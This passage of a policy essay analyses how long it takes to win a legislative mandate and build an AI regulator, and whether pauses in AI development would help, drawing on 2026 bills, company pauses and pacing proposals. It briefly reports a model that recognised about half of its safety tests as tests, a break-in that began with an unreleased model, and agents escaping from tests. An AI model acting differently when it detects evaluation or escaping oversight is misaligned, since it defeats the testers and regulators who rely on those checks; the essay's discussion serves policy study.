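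Meanwhile, Congress showed that it can move quickly when enough members of both parties and the White House want the same thing. A bill to speed up permits for energy projects and data centres, introduced in September, passed the House by 249 votes to 176 less than three months later, on 1 December, and went to the President, who was expected to sign it (The Ritz Herald's *Congress Clears Major Energy Permitting Overhaul as Shutdown Talks Continue* (2026)). The companies that would have to obey an AI regulator were among those that stood to gain from faster permits.

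### Where state bills stop

State legislatures provide many more cases than Congress. Khan and colleagues studied 1,419 state AI bills and separated two stages at which a bill can fail. Referral to a specialist committee was the main barrier to a floor vote. After that, bipartisan support mattered most to whether a bill became law. States still enacted AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

The high failure rate of AI bills is less unusual than the study's title, *The Bottleneck in AI Governance*, might suggest. *How Predictable is Your State?* (2018) covered about a million state bills on every subject and found that an average of 41% got a floor vote or passed their first chamber. Most bills on any subject die in committee, and many of their sponsors expected this. The failure rate is therefore weak evidence of opposition to AI regulation in particular.

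A North Carolina bill shows how a proposal can stall without anyone voting against it. Two committees approved House Bill 934 within about a week in spring 2025. It then went to a third committee, on election law, and was still there when *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) examined the state's AI policy. In the meantime, an executive order created a council on AI. Officials got part of a mandate sooner by avoiding the legislature, but it carries less authority, and the state's plan relies on redirecting existing funds rather than new money.

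In Utah, the obstacle was the White House. A bill requiring large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents passed a state House committee without dissent in 2026. It died in the state Senate after the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to what it called "an unfixable bill", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The bill's author, Doug Fiefia, was a Republican, like the president. In June he beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so he could try again in the state Senate.

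### How time makes and unmakes a mandate

What people do during the waiting time can bring a mandate closer or delay it, but the sum W + B doesn't account for this.

Time can help by letting legislators improve a bill and find allies for it. Between June and November, the FRONTIER Act went from a discussion draft to a bill with 11 co-sponsors from both parties, and Trahan dropped a provision, opposed by many states, that would have banned stronger state laws. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed a caucus on AI safety that plans to investigate incidents as they happen and advise Congress on how to respond. None of this guarantees a law, but fewer members would have to start from scratch after the next incident.

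Time can also weaken the political mandate, most obviously because people lose interest. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described an "issue-attention cycle", in which public alarm over a problem gives way to boredom once people realise what solving it would require. Support for price controls faded after 1945, and support for the Dodd-Frank Act weakened while agencies were still writing its rules. AI still mattered to voters in November 2026, more than three months after the Hugging Face disclosure. But several new incidents occurred during those months, so we can't tell how long one incident would have kept the public's attention.

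Delay also gives opponents time to organise, though industry lobbying has had mixed results. The trade group CCIA asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, but he signed it. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Lobbying is easier when one person can stop a law. Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg reportedly told Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. If he and others persuade the President to veto a bill, they need the support of only 34 senators to sustain the veto.

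Unlike public opinion, legislation has a fixed deadline, because every bill that this Congress has not passed expires when the new one meets in January. Sponsors can introduce the same text again the next day, but it has to go back through the committees, some of which will have new chairs with other priorities. Several incoming chairs are already lobbying against a special AI committee because it would take work away from their own committees.

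These examples suggest that waiting doesn't produce a mandate by itself. Advocates can use the time to draft laws and build support, but opponents can also use it to work against them.

### When a regulator finds the danger itself

Regulatory capacity can also shorten W if official experts discover a danger that makes legislators act. Kelsey's review of thalidomide is the best example. If nobody at the FDA had been able to see the gaps in the company's evidence, Americans would probably have learned of the danger only after far more children had been injured.

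The evidence for this link is thinner for AI. In May 2026 Anthropic gave members of the House Homeland Security Committee a live demonstration of how its Mythos model finds flaws in software. The committee held a hearing on the subject in June, and its Republicans later introduced four bills on AI and computer security, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*. One bill would fund a pilot program to recruit AI specialists into government. This sequence suggests that seeing a dangerous ability can prompt legislation, but the committee was already investigating AI, and a company ran the demonstration.

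Official tests have also clearly failed to produce a mandate in some cases. Airport screeners kept missing weapons in official tests for more than 20 years, and Congress replaced them only after the September 11 attacks. AISI has found weaknesses in dozens of models and still has no power to make a company fix them. A test result shows only what might happen, so legislators don't have to face victims as they do after a disaster. Official tests would have even less chance of changing minds in the United States while CAISI can't publish its results.

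Legislatures also need their own expertise. *Regulating AI* (2026), a study of state policy, cites earlier research which found that states with AI committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. The committees it describes investigate AI and publish recommendations, so they may help legislators understand what to do. But a state that already wanted to regulate AI would also be more likely to set up a committee, so the correlation alone doesn't show that committees help.

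A lack of capacity can also delay a mandate. Obernolte withdrew his request for $100 million partly because nobody knew what CAISI would need. A larger and more experienced CAISI could have given Congress a plan with cost estimates, but building that capacity would have required more money first. A government can break this cycle by starting with a small budget and a few clear tasks, then using the results to justify the next increase. That takes several budget years, so time and mandate can both limit the same agency.

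### Writing the law before the next shock

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued after the elections that supporters of AI regulation should use the time before the next shock to write the laws they will want after it. He thinks the Hugging Face break-in and the public resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, did more than anything else to build support in Congress. But he doubts there are enough votes to override a veto of strong rules, and guesses that getting those votes or changing Trump's mind would take another event at least as shocking. He reasons that if political willingness could soon be 10 or 100 times greater, many people should prepare for that while they still have time to think.

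Having a bill ready before a shock might matter a great deal, as an example with invented figures illustrates. Suppose a strong law has a 20% chance of passing in the first month after a shock, and that the chance halves each month it doesn't pass, as attention fades. The total chance is then about 35%. If supporters spend the first two months drafting, it falls to about 10%. With one such shock every two years, the average wait for a law would be about six years with a bill ready and about 20 without one. Preparation would matter less if attention faded more slowly.

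Wiblin also expects political changes to make existing drafts a poor fit. Today's proposals are designed to interfere with companies as little as possible, but after a serious disaster the public might want to punish them. Legislators who had never studied AI would suddenly be making the decisions, and they would need to explain the law to voters in a sentence or two. A draft that only specialists can follow might lose to a worse one with a clearer purpose.

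The main objection is that laws passed in a crisis are often bad. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) compares them to hasty software patches, which solve the immediate problem but make every later repair harder. Congress has never passed a comprehensive privacy law, for example, but in 1988 it protected people's video rental records after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee. The law did not cover most other personal data. Ramzanali and Lenhart would rather Congress create an expert agency with broad powers over technology companies than pass one narrow AI law after each incident.

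Their argument counts against improvised laws more than prepared ones. The 1938 and 1962 drug laws both passed after scandals, and the FDA still relies on their basic requirements. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the 1962 law had sharply reduced the number of new drugs and done patients more harm than good. But he objected mainly to the cost of proving that drugs worked, and Kefauver's staff had considered requiring that proof long before the scandal. Careful drafting gives legislators time to find mistakes in a law, but the policy behind it may still be a bad idea.

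Legislators can also rush without a disaster. A campaign group quoted in Common Dreams' *'Death Sentence for Our Planet'* (2026) said the permitting law of December 2026 skipped the usual Senate committee hearings, and the law's opponents accused its supporters of rushing to finish before the new Congress arrived.

People who prepare an AI law can't know what the next shock will be. A bill about agents escaping from tests might be of little use after an attack that a person carried out with AI's help. Drafters could reduce this risk by writing the parts that almost any response would need, such as emergency hiring rules, access to models and records, money for testers and a fast appeals process, and leaving the specific prohibitions until the facts are known. It would also help to publish the draft early, so that critics can find its faults before anyone is in a hurry.

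AI companies can also prepare bills in advance. In late 2026 somebody leaked a bill that Anthropic had privately shared with lawmakers. It would have overridden state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, and let companies pay the evaluators who check their models. Critics thought its test for blocking a dangerous model was too strict for any official to meet. After the leak, Anthropic promised to rewrite parts of the bill. If a disaster had given legislators only a few weeks to act, they might have used the bill simply because it was finished.

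## Does building regulatory capacity require a pause in AI development?

A pause would help most if a regulator had a sufficient mandate but needed more time to prepare. It would help much less if the regulator were still waiting for a law to give it that mandate, and a legislature that can't agree to create a regulator probably won't agree to a pause either. A pause could also speed up or delay legislation, depending on whether it alarms or reassures legislators.

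### What supporters of a pause want the time for

The best-known call for a pause came from the Future of Life Institute (2023), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks. In an open letter of 22 March, it asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Developers would use the time to agree on shared safety protocols with independent oversight. The institute also wanted governments to create new regulatory authorities, track computing power and make developers liable for harm. Three weeks later, it published *Policymaking In The Pause* (2023), whose recommendations included capable national AI agencies and compulsory outside audits.

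The six-month pause proposed in the 2023 open letter would have been long enough to write a few simple rules. The Office of Price Administration froze most consumer prices three months after Congress gave it the power to, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau took 18 months to issue its first new rules. A government could also take the first steps toward regulating AI without a pause. AI companies didn't pause, and the UK's AI Safety Institute was testing unreleased frontier models about a year after the letter.

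Holden Karnofsky's 2023 essay *We're Not Ready* favored a much longer halt, for a different purpose. He wrote that if everyone shared his views, governments would stop work on more capable general AI until researchers knew how to go a little further at negligible risk of catastrophe. He thought it plausible that a series of pauses, with small advances between them, could last for decades. Governments' main role would be to enforce the halt while others improved information security and alignment. Karnofsky disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

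In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,134 signatures at its launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories thought society might need to "buy time to address emerging risks, develop security measures, and strengthen oversight", as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, but they didn't ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, wanted a pause so that governments could build capacity.

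That September, Dario Amodei, who signed the letter, argued that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger. He wanted to use the time to advance alignment, according to the passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also called for more time for outside evaluators. But he does not want a full stop, and in November he wrote that pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable", according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hopes for voluntary slowdowns until "shared safety bars are established" (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*).

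Most advocates of a pause want time for research and for agreement on standards, and a new regulator is only part of their plans. The proposal closest to a pause for building regulatory capacity is the "regulatory pause" in Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of a 2023 debate among people worried about AI. Governments would stop frontier development only until they had set up an agency similar to the FDA. The agency would then approve minor systems quickly and examine frontier models for signs of danger.

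### Adding a pause to the timing condition

Let P be the number of years by which a pause delays D, the date when AI systems arrive that the regulator must be able to handle. The regulator is ready in time if

W + B ≤ D + P.

As before, W is the wait for a mandate and B is the building time. If W + B is larger than D, the pause has to make up the difference. The figures in these four cases are invented and are in years.

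| Situation | W | B | D | P | Regulator ready | Systems arrive | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow regulator with a mandate | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | Year 3 | Year 3 | Just in time |
| Quick regulator with a mandate | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | A year early |
| Late mandate, voluntary pause | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | Year 5 | Year 3 | Two years late |
| Late mandate, compulsory pause that needs the same mandate | 4 | 1 | 2 | 0 | Year 5 | Year 2 | Three years late |

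The quick regulator needs no pause. The slow one is a year short, which could be fixed either by a one-year pause or by a bigger budget that cut the time it takes to build capacity from three years to two.

If the mandate is late, a voluntary one-year pause ends before the law passes and leaves a gap of two years. Passing the law three years sooner would close the whole gap without a pause. A compulsory pause does even less if it depends on the same mandate as the regulator, because legislators would grant both in year four, two years after the dangerous systems had arrived. The pause might hold back later systems, but it would come too late to change D.

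P can also be much shorter than the halt. Astral Codex Ten notes that most people in the 2023 debate expected companies to need more than six months to prepare for their next big training run, so a six-month halt might not have delayed anything. During a longer halt, companies could improve their methods and buy more chips, then train a much larger model as soon as it ended. People in this debate call this stored-up progress a "compute overhang". If companies made up half of the lost time this way, the slow regulator would need a two-year halt to gain its one year.

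The size of the overhang depends largely on whether companies keep buying chips. Nora Belrose, who argued against a pause in the same debate, said that chips' performance per dollar doubles every 2.5 years. At that rate, a company can buy about 32% more computing power for the same money after a year. Spending can grow much faster. Thomas Larsen, another participant, estimated that the computing power available to AI companies was growing about fourfold a year. A ban on training that did not restrict chip purchases could therefore end with a sudden jump while the new regulator was handling its first real cases.

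### What a pause would do to the law and the job

The table holds W fixed, but a pause could change it. Without a pause, the regulator with a late mandate is three years late. If a voluntary one-year pause by companies persuaded legislators to act two years sooner, W would fall to two and the regulator would be just in time. If the pause instead led legislators to wait a year longer, W would rise to five and the regulator would still be three years late, as it would be without a pause.

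Either effect is plausible. A company that gives up revenue to pause makes its warnings more believable. Karnofsky hoped that a moratorium passed by Congress would show other countries how serious the danger was, even if enforcement was weak at first. If the law let companies resume once the regulator was ready, a compulsory pause would also give them a strong interest in seeing it well funded.

If Wiblin is right that legislators will need another shock before they pass strong rules, a pause could also delay those rules, because there would probably be fewer shocks if companies stopped building more capable models. Legislators might conclude that the industry could control itself. Karnofsky worried that after a badly designed pause, the public might decide that its supporters had given a false warning. Nobody has measured these effects, and the same pause could alarm some legislators while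 it reassured others.

Political urgency may also fade during the pause, perhaps just as the regulator asks for its second budget. Legislators could guard against this by granting several years of funding at the start, or by exempting the regulator from annual funding votes, as Congress did for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

The timing condition also doesn't reflect that the regulator's job will probably get harder as models improve. Suppose a regulator starts with no skill and gains one unit a year, while the skill needed to judge the latest models starts at three units and rises by half a unit a year. The regulator catches up after six years, when both reach six units. If a pause freezes the requirement at three units, the regulator catches up after three years.

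If the requirement rises by 1.5 units a year, the regulator never catches up without a pause. A three-year pause would bring it level, but it would fall behind again as soon as the pause ended. It could keep up only if progress stayed below one unit a year from then on. A lasting limit on the pace of progress would therefore suit this regulator better than a single pause, and this is roughly what people mean by "pacing" AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country or group of countries can build AI above a given level of capability.

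A regulator might learn more slowly during a pause, because its staff would see no new frontier models. If it learned at 60% of its normal rate, it would need five years instead of three to become able to judge today's models. Belrose similarly argued that alignment researchers would learn less if they could test their ideas only on older models. But people still understand existing models poorly. Amodei has called them an "almost endless gold mine of insight", so official testers would have plenty to study for a year or two.

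### Who would enforce a compulsory pause?

A government needs some regulatory capacity to enforce a pause, even one meant to build that capacity. In *What's in a Pause?* (2023), David Manheim wrote that governments couldn't monitor an immediate, temporary pause, much less enforce one. He wanted countries to build the capacity to monitor AI systems first, while clarifying their legal powers and setting a timetable for an international moratorium.

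Supporters of a pause can reply that stopping a large training run is easier than judging whether a model is safe. An inspector who checks whether a data centre is running a forbidden training run doesn't have to know whether the resulting model would deceive its testers. PauseAI (2024), a campaign group, lists ways to detect forbidden training, including tracking chips, inspecting data centres, monitoring energy use and rewarding whistleblowers. It adds that the supply chain for AI chips is highly centralised, which makes the chips easier to track.

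A pause might therefore have a shorter waiting time and building time than a full regulator. Suppose a pause law takes one year to pass and inspectors need six months to prepare. The pause would start after 18 months, in time for a D of two years. If the full regulator still needs four years to get its mandate and one year to build, the pause has to delay D by three years. A legislature would have to stop an industry for three years while remaining unable to agree on how to regulate it, which is possible but hard to imagine.

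Governments can sometimes use existing powers, as American officials did when they restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The officials also made OpenAI split the rollout of GPT-5.6 into restricted tiers, as Fortune (2026) reported that July. But these measures only restricted who could use finished models, so companies could still train new ones and run them internally. The Hugging Face break-in that summer began with a model that OpenAI had not released.

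Another legislature might also act sooner. PauseAI thinks California could impose a pause alone because so many leading AI companies are based there. Wiblin wants the state to take big steps immediately as a stopgap until Congress can act. A state law would avoid a presidential veto, but companies could challenge it in court or try to move the restricted work elsewhere.

Even a simple limit on training becomes harder to enforce over time. PauseAI's proposed limits include a ceiling of 10²⁵ calculations for training a general model. Matthew Barnett, another participant in the 2023 debate, cites an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu that better methods halved the computing needed for a given result in computer vision about every nine months. If the same rate held for general models, a developer could get the same result after three years with one-sixteenth of the calculations, or about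 6 × 10²³. The regulator would have to keep lowering the limit and watching more data centres, so it would need more capacity the longer the pause lasted.

### The company pauses of 2026

Companies can stop development without waiting for a law, but each has a reason to wait for its competitors. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the leaders of American AI companies increasingly agree that progress may have to slow, but that none can risk slowing down alone.

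OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless both paused some training that summer. Fortune (2026) reported that some people in the industry saw these pauses as a direct result of the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. OpenAI stopped its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more safety tests on its new model, Astra. Rodriguez (2026) writes in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that the testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it recognised about half of the tests as tests. OpenAI, which decided for itself how long to wait, released Astra anyway.

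Anthropic then delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Freedom Bunker's hostile account of Amodei's essay, reports that he called the delay "very substantial", since American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and said Anthropic would extend it if progress was too slow.

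No government clearly added regulatory capacity because of these pauses, as some might have if pauses give governments room to build it. The EU's AI Office made its first formal requests for information in August, on a timetable legislators had set two years earlier. The UK announced more money for AISI in October, after the summer pauses, but the Hugging Face break-in gave it a reason to do so whether or not companies had paused. The US Congress passed none of the main frontier AI bills.

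This is a very weak test, mainly because the pauses were short. Six weeks is about 6% of the 24 months that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission gives a new inspector to qualify. The AI Office can take more than six weeks to hire one person. Governments also had no promise that the pauses would last, so they could not sensibly plan recruitment around them.

The rest of the industry also continued developing AI. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, the last just as Anthropic's delay was beginning. P may have been close to zero for the industry as a whole. A fairer test would be a pause of at least a year, announced in advance and observed by every leading developer, in a country that had already funded its regulator.

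### Pauses that outlast their purpose or push work abroad

A longer pause would test the idea better but would be riskier. In 2023 Barnett put the chance that governments would restrict advanced AI for more than ten years, with no fixed end date, at between 10% and 50%. He cited Germany, which announced a three-month halt to some of its nuclear power after the 2011 Fukushima accident and eventually phased out nuclear power altogether. He expected a temporary AI moratorium to be hard to lift if companies first had to prove that their models were safe, since nobody knows how to prove that.

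Barnett's argument is weaker against a pause that ends when the regulator is ready. Lawmakers can check whether the regulator has trained staff, access to models and a working appeals process without settling whether advanced AI is safe. But the regulator's leaders might be reluctant to declare it ready, because people would blame them for the first disaster afterwards.

According to Astral Codex Ten, Belrose thought a realistic pause would backfire because it would leave out some countries. She expected the researchers who cared least about safety to move to those countries, whose governments would invest heavily to overtake the countries that had paused. She also expected some developers to train models secretly on computers abroad and others to exploit gaps in the definition of a frontier model. If she is right, the regulator would spend the pause preparing to supervise an industry that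 was partly moving beyond its reach.

The American lead over China limits how long the United States could pause alone. Amodei estimates that this lead is rarely more than six to 12 months. The slow regulator in the table needs a one-year pause, which would use up the whole lead even if it were 12 months. Chinese developers could narrow the gap faster if they stole American models or bought more advanced chips. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the lead is effectively larger than Amodei suggests and that the United States has ways to manage the risk.

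An international agreement would remove much of this problem, but neither government seemed eager for one in September. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Donald Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins", and that a Chinese newspaper described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold back China's AI development. Manheim thinks most treaties do some good even if they fall short of their aims, and points to the successful ban on ozone-depleting chemicals. But those chemicals had substitutes, and a country that gives up more capable AI may have no comparable substitute.

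A pause would also delay any benefits from the next generation of models. In *ModelTalk*, Schneider, Lambert and Sun discuss what society might lose in an 18-month pause, including cancer cures. Rodriguez answers that people could keep using today's models, which they have barely begun to apply to science and medicine. Both points can be true, and the loss from a pause depends on how much more the next generation could do than better use of the current one.

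### Buying time without a general halt

The most obvious alternative to a pause is more money for regulators. It can shorten the building time, B, doesn't need China's agreement, and would still be useful if dangerous systems arrived later than expected. Fist, Khan and colleagues judge policies partly by this last standard in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. They propose helping the US government understand automated AI research, and speeding up technology that would let rival countries verify each other's compliance with an agreement. They aren't certain that slowing down would be worth the drawbacks, but they think their preferred way of doing it will be impossible without this preparation. However, money can't quickly produce experienced evaluators or tests that nobody has invented. If a bigger budget cuts the slow regulator's building time only from three years to two and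 a half, the regulator still needs a six-month delay.

A legislature could also pass a law now that takes effect only when AI becomes dangerous, so that the law is ready before the danger arrives. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds for when automated AI research poses severe risks. Once a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move resources into safer work or into spreading the benefits of existing AI. Amodei similarly wanted governments to lay foundations for responding faster to new dangers.

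The trigger is hard to define. Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* favours clear limits, so that officials can't shut down a model because they dislike the company. It cites Anthropic's draft bill, which defined a catastrophic risk as materially contributing to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. These numbers are clear, but to act before a disaster, an official would have to predict that a model could cause that much harm. The prediction would depend on tests, which are less reliable when models recognise them. A triggered law shortens the wait for a mandate, but regulators would still need skilled testers.

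Manheim proposed that every country pass a law in 2023 that would ban new systems larger than GPT-4 starting in 2025, unless an international body had reviewed them. The deadline would have put pressure on governments to create that body in time. No such body existed in 2025, so governments would have had to either enforce a very broad ban or repeal it.

Amodei's preferred speed limit would spread the delay over several models. He wants Congress to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to help build the next one. Suppose dangerous systems are two years away and companies need four more generations of models to reach them, each taking six months. A 90-day wait before each generation would add 360 days. That is almost the full year that the slow regulator needs, and its staff would have new models to practise on throughout. Anthropic's own waiting period of 14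 days would add only 56 days. These figures are upper limits because a company could continue other research during each wait.

A qualified agency could extend Amodei's waiting period. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that the regulator would become the plan's single point of failure, because Amodei does not explain how to keep the officials in check (reported by Freedom Bunker). The waits would also achieve little if evaluators had too little access to the new model to make use of the time. According to thezvi, companies that promised evaluators the same access as employees have not fully provided it, partly to protect their intellectual property.

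### Pausing until the regulator is ready

A legislature that already supports both a regulator and a pause could link them in one law. The regulator would receive its mandate on the day the pause began, and the pause would end when the regulator had met certain milestones. This would give a slow regulator the year or so it needs, but it would not persuade legislators who don't want a regulator.

Biologists did something similar in 1974, when leading figures in the field called for a voluntary halt to certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February to agree on precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976. Research resumed under the new rules. A small group of scientists could organise the halt partly because little commercial money was at stake, and because the government funded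 much of the work and could withdraw its grants. AI companies have far more to lose, so a voluntary pause in AI development would be harder to sustain.

Milestones based only on headcount would repeat the mistake of the Transportation Security Administration, which met its hiring deadlines while its screeners kept missing weapons. Better milestones would test whether the agency can do its job. For example, outside researchers could secretly give some models a dangerous behaviour and ask the agency's evaluators to find it.

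Such a test would need a fair number of models. If the evaluators had to catch the planted problems in at least nine of ten models, an agency that catches only 70% would pass about 15% of the time. If the standard were at least 27 of 30, the same agency would pass about 1% of the time, while one that catches 95% would pass about 94% of the time. Although producing 30 convincing models would be expensive, and the evaluators might still miss problems that nobody had thought to plant, the legislature would learn much more from the test than from a list of new employees.

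The milestones should also cover simpler tasks, such as receiving an incident report at night, obtaining a company's records and defending an order in court. Once the agency had met the milestones, the legislature could lift the limits on training in steps and let the agency review the models at each step, which would reduce the jump in capabilities from any compute overhang.

Supporters and opponents of the pause might both try to cut the agency's budget. If the pause has no end date, people who want a permanent ban could prolong it by keeping the agency underfunded. If the pause ends on a fixed date whatever happens, companies that oppose regulation could lobby for the same cuts and wait for it to expire. Legislators could reduce both temptations by funding the agency's first three years in the law that starts the pause, and by requiring a new vote to extend the pause beyond, say, 18 months.
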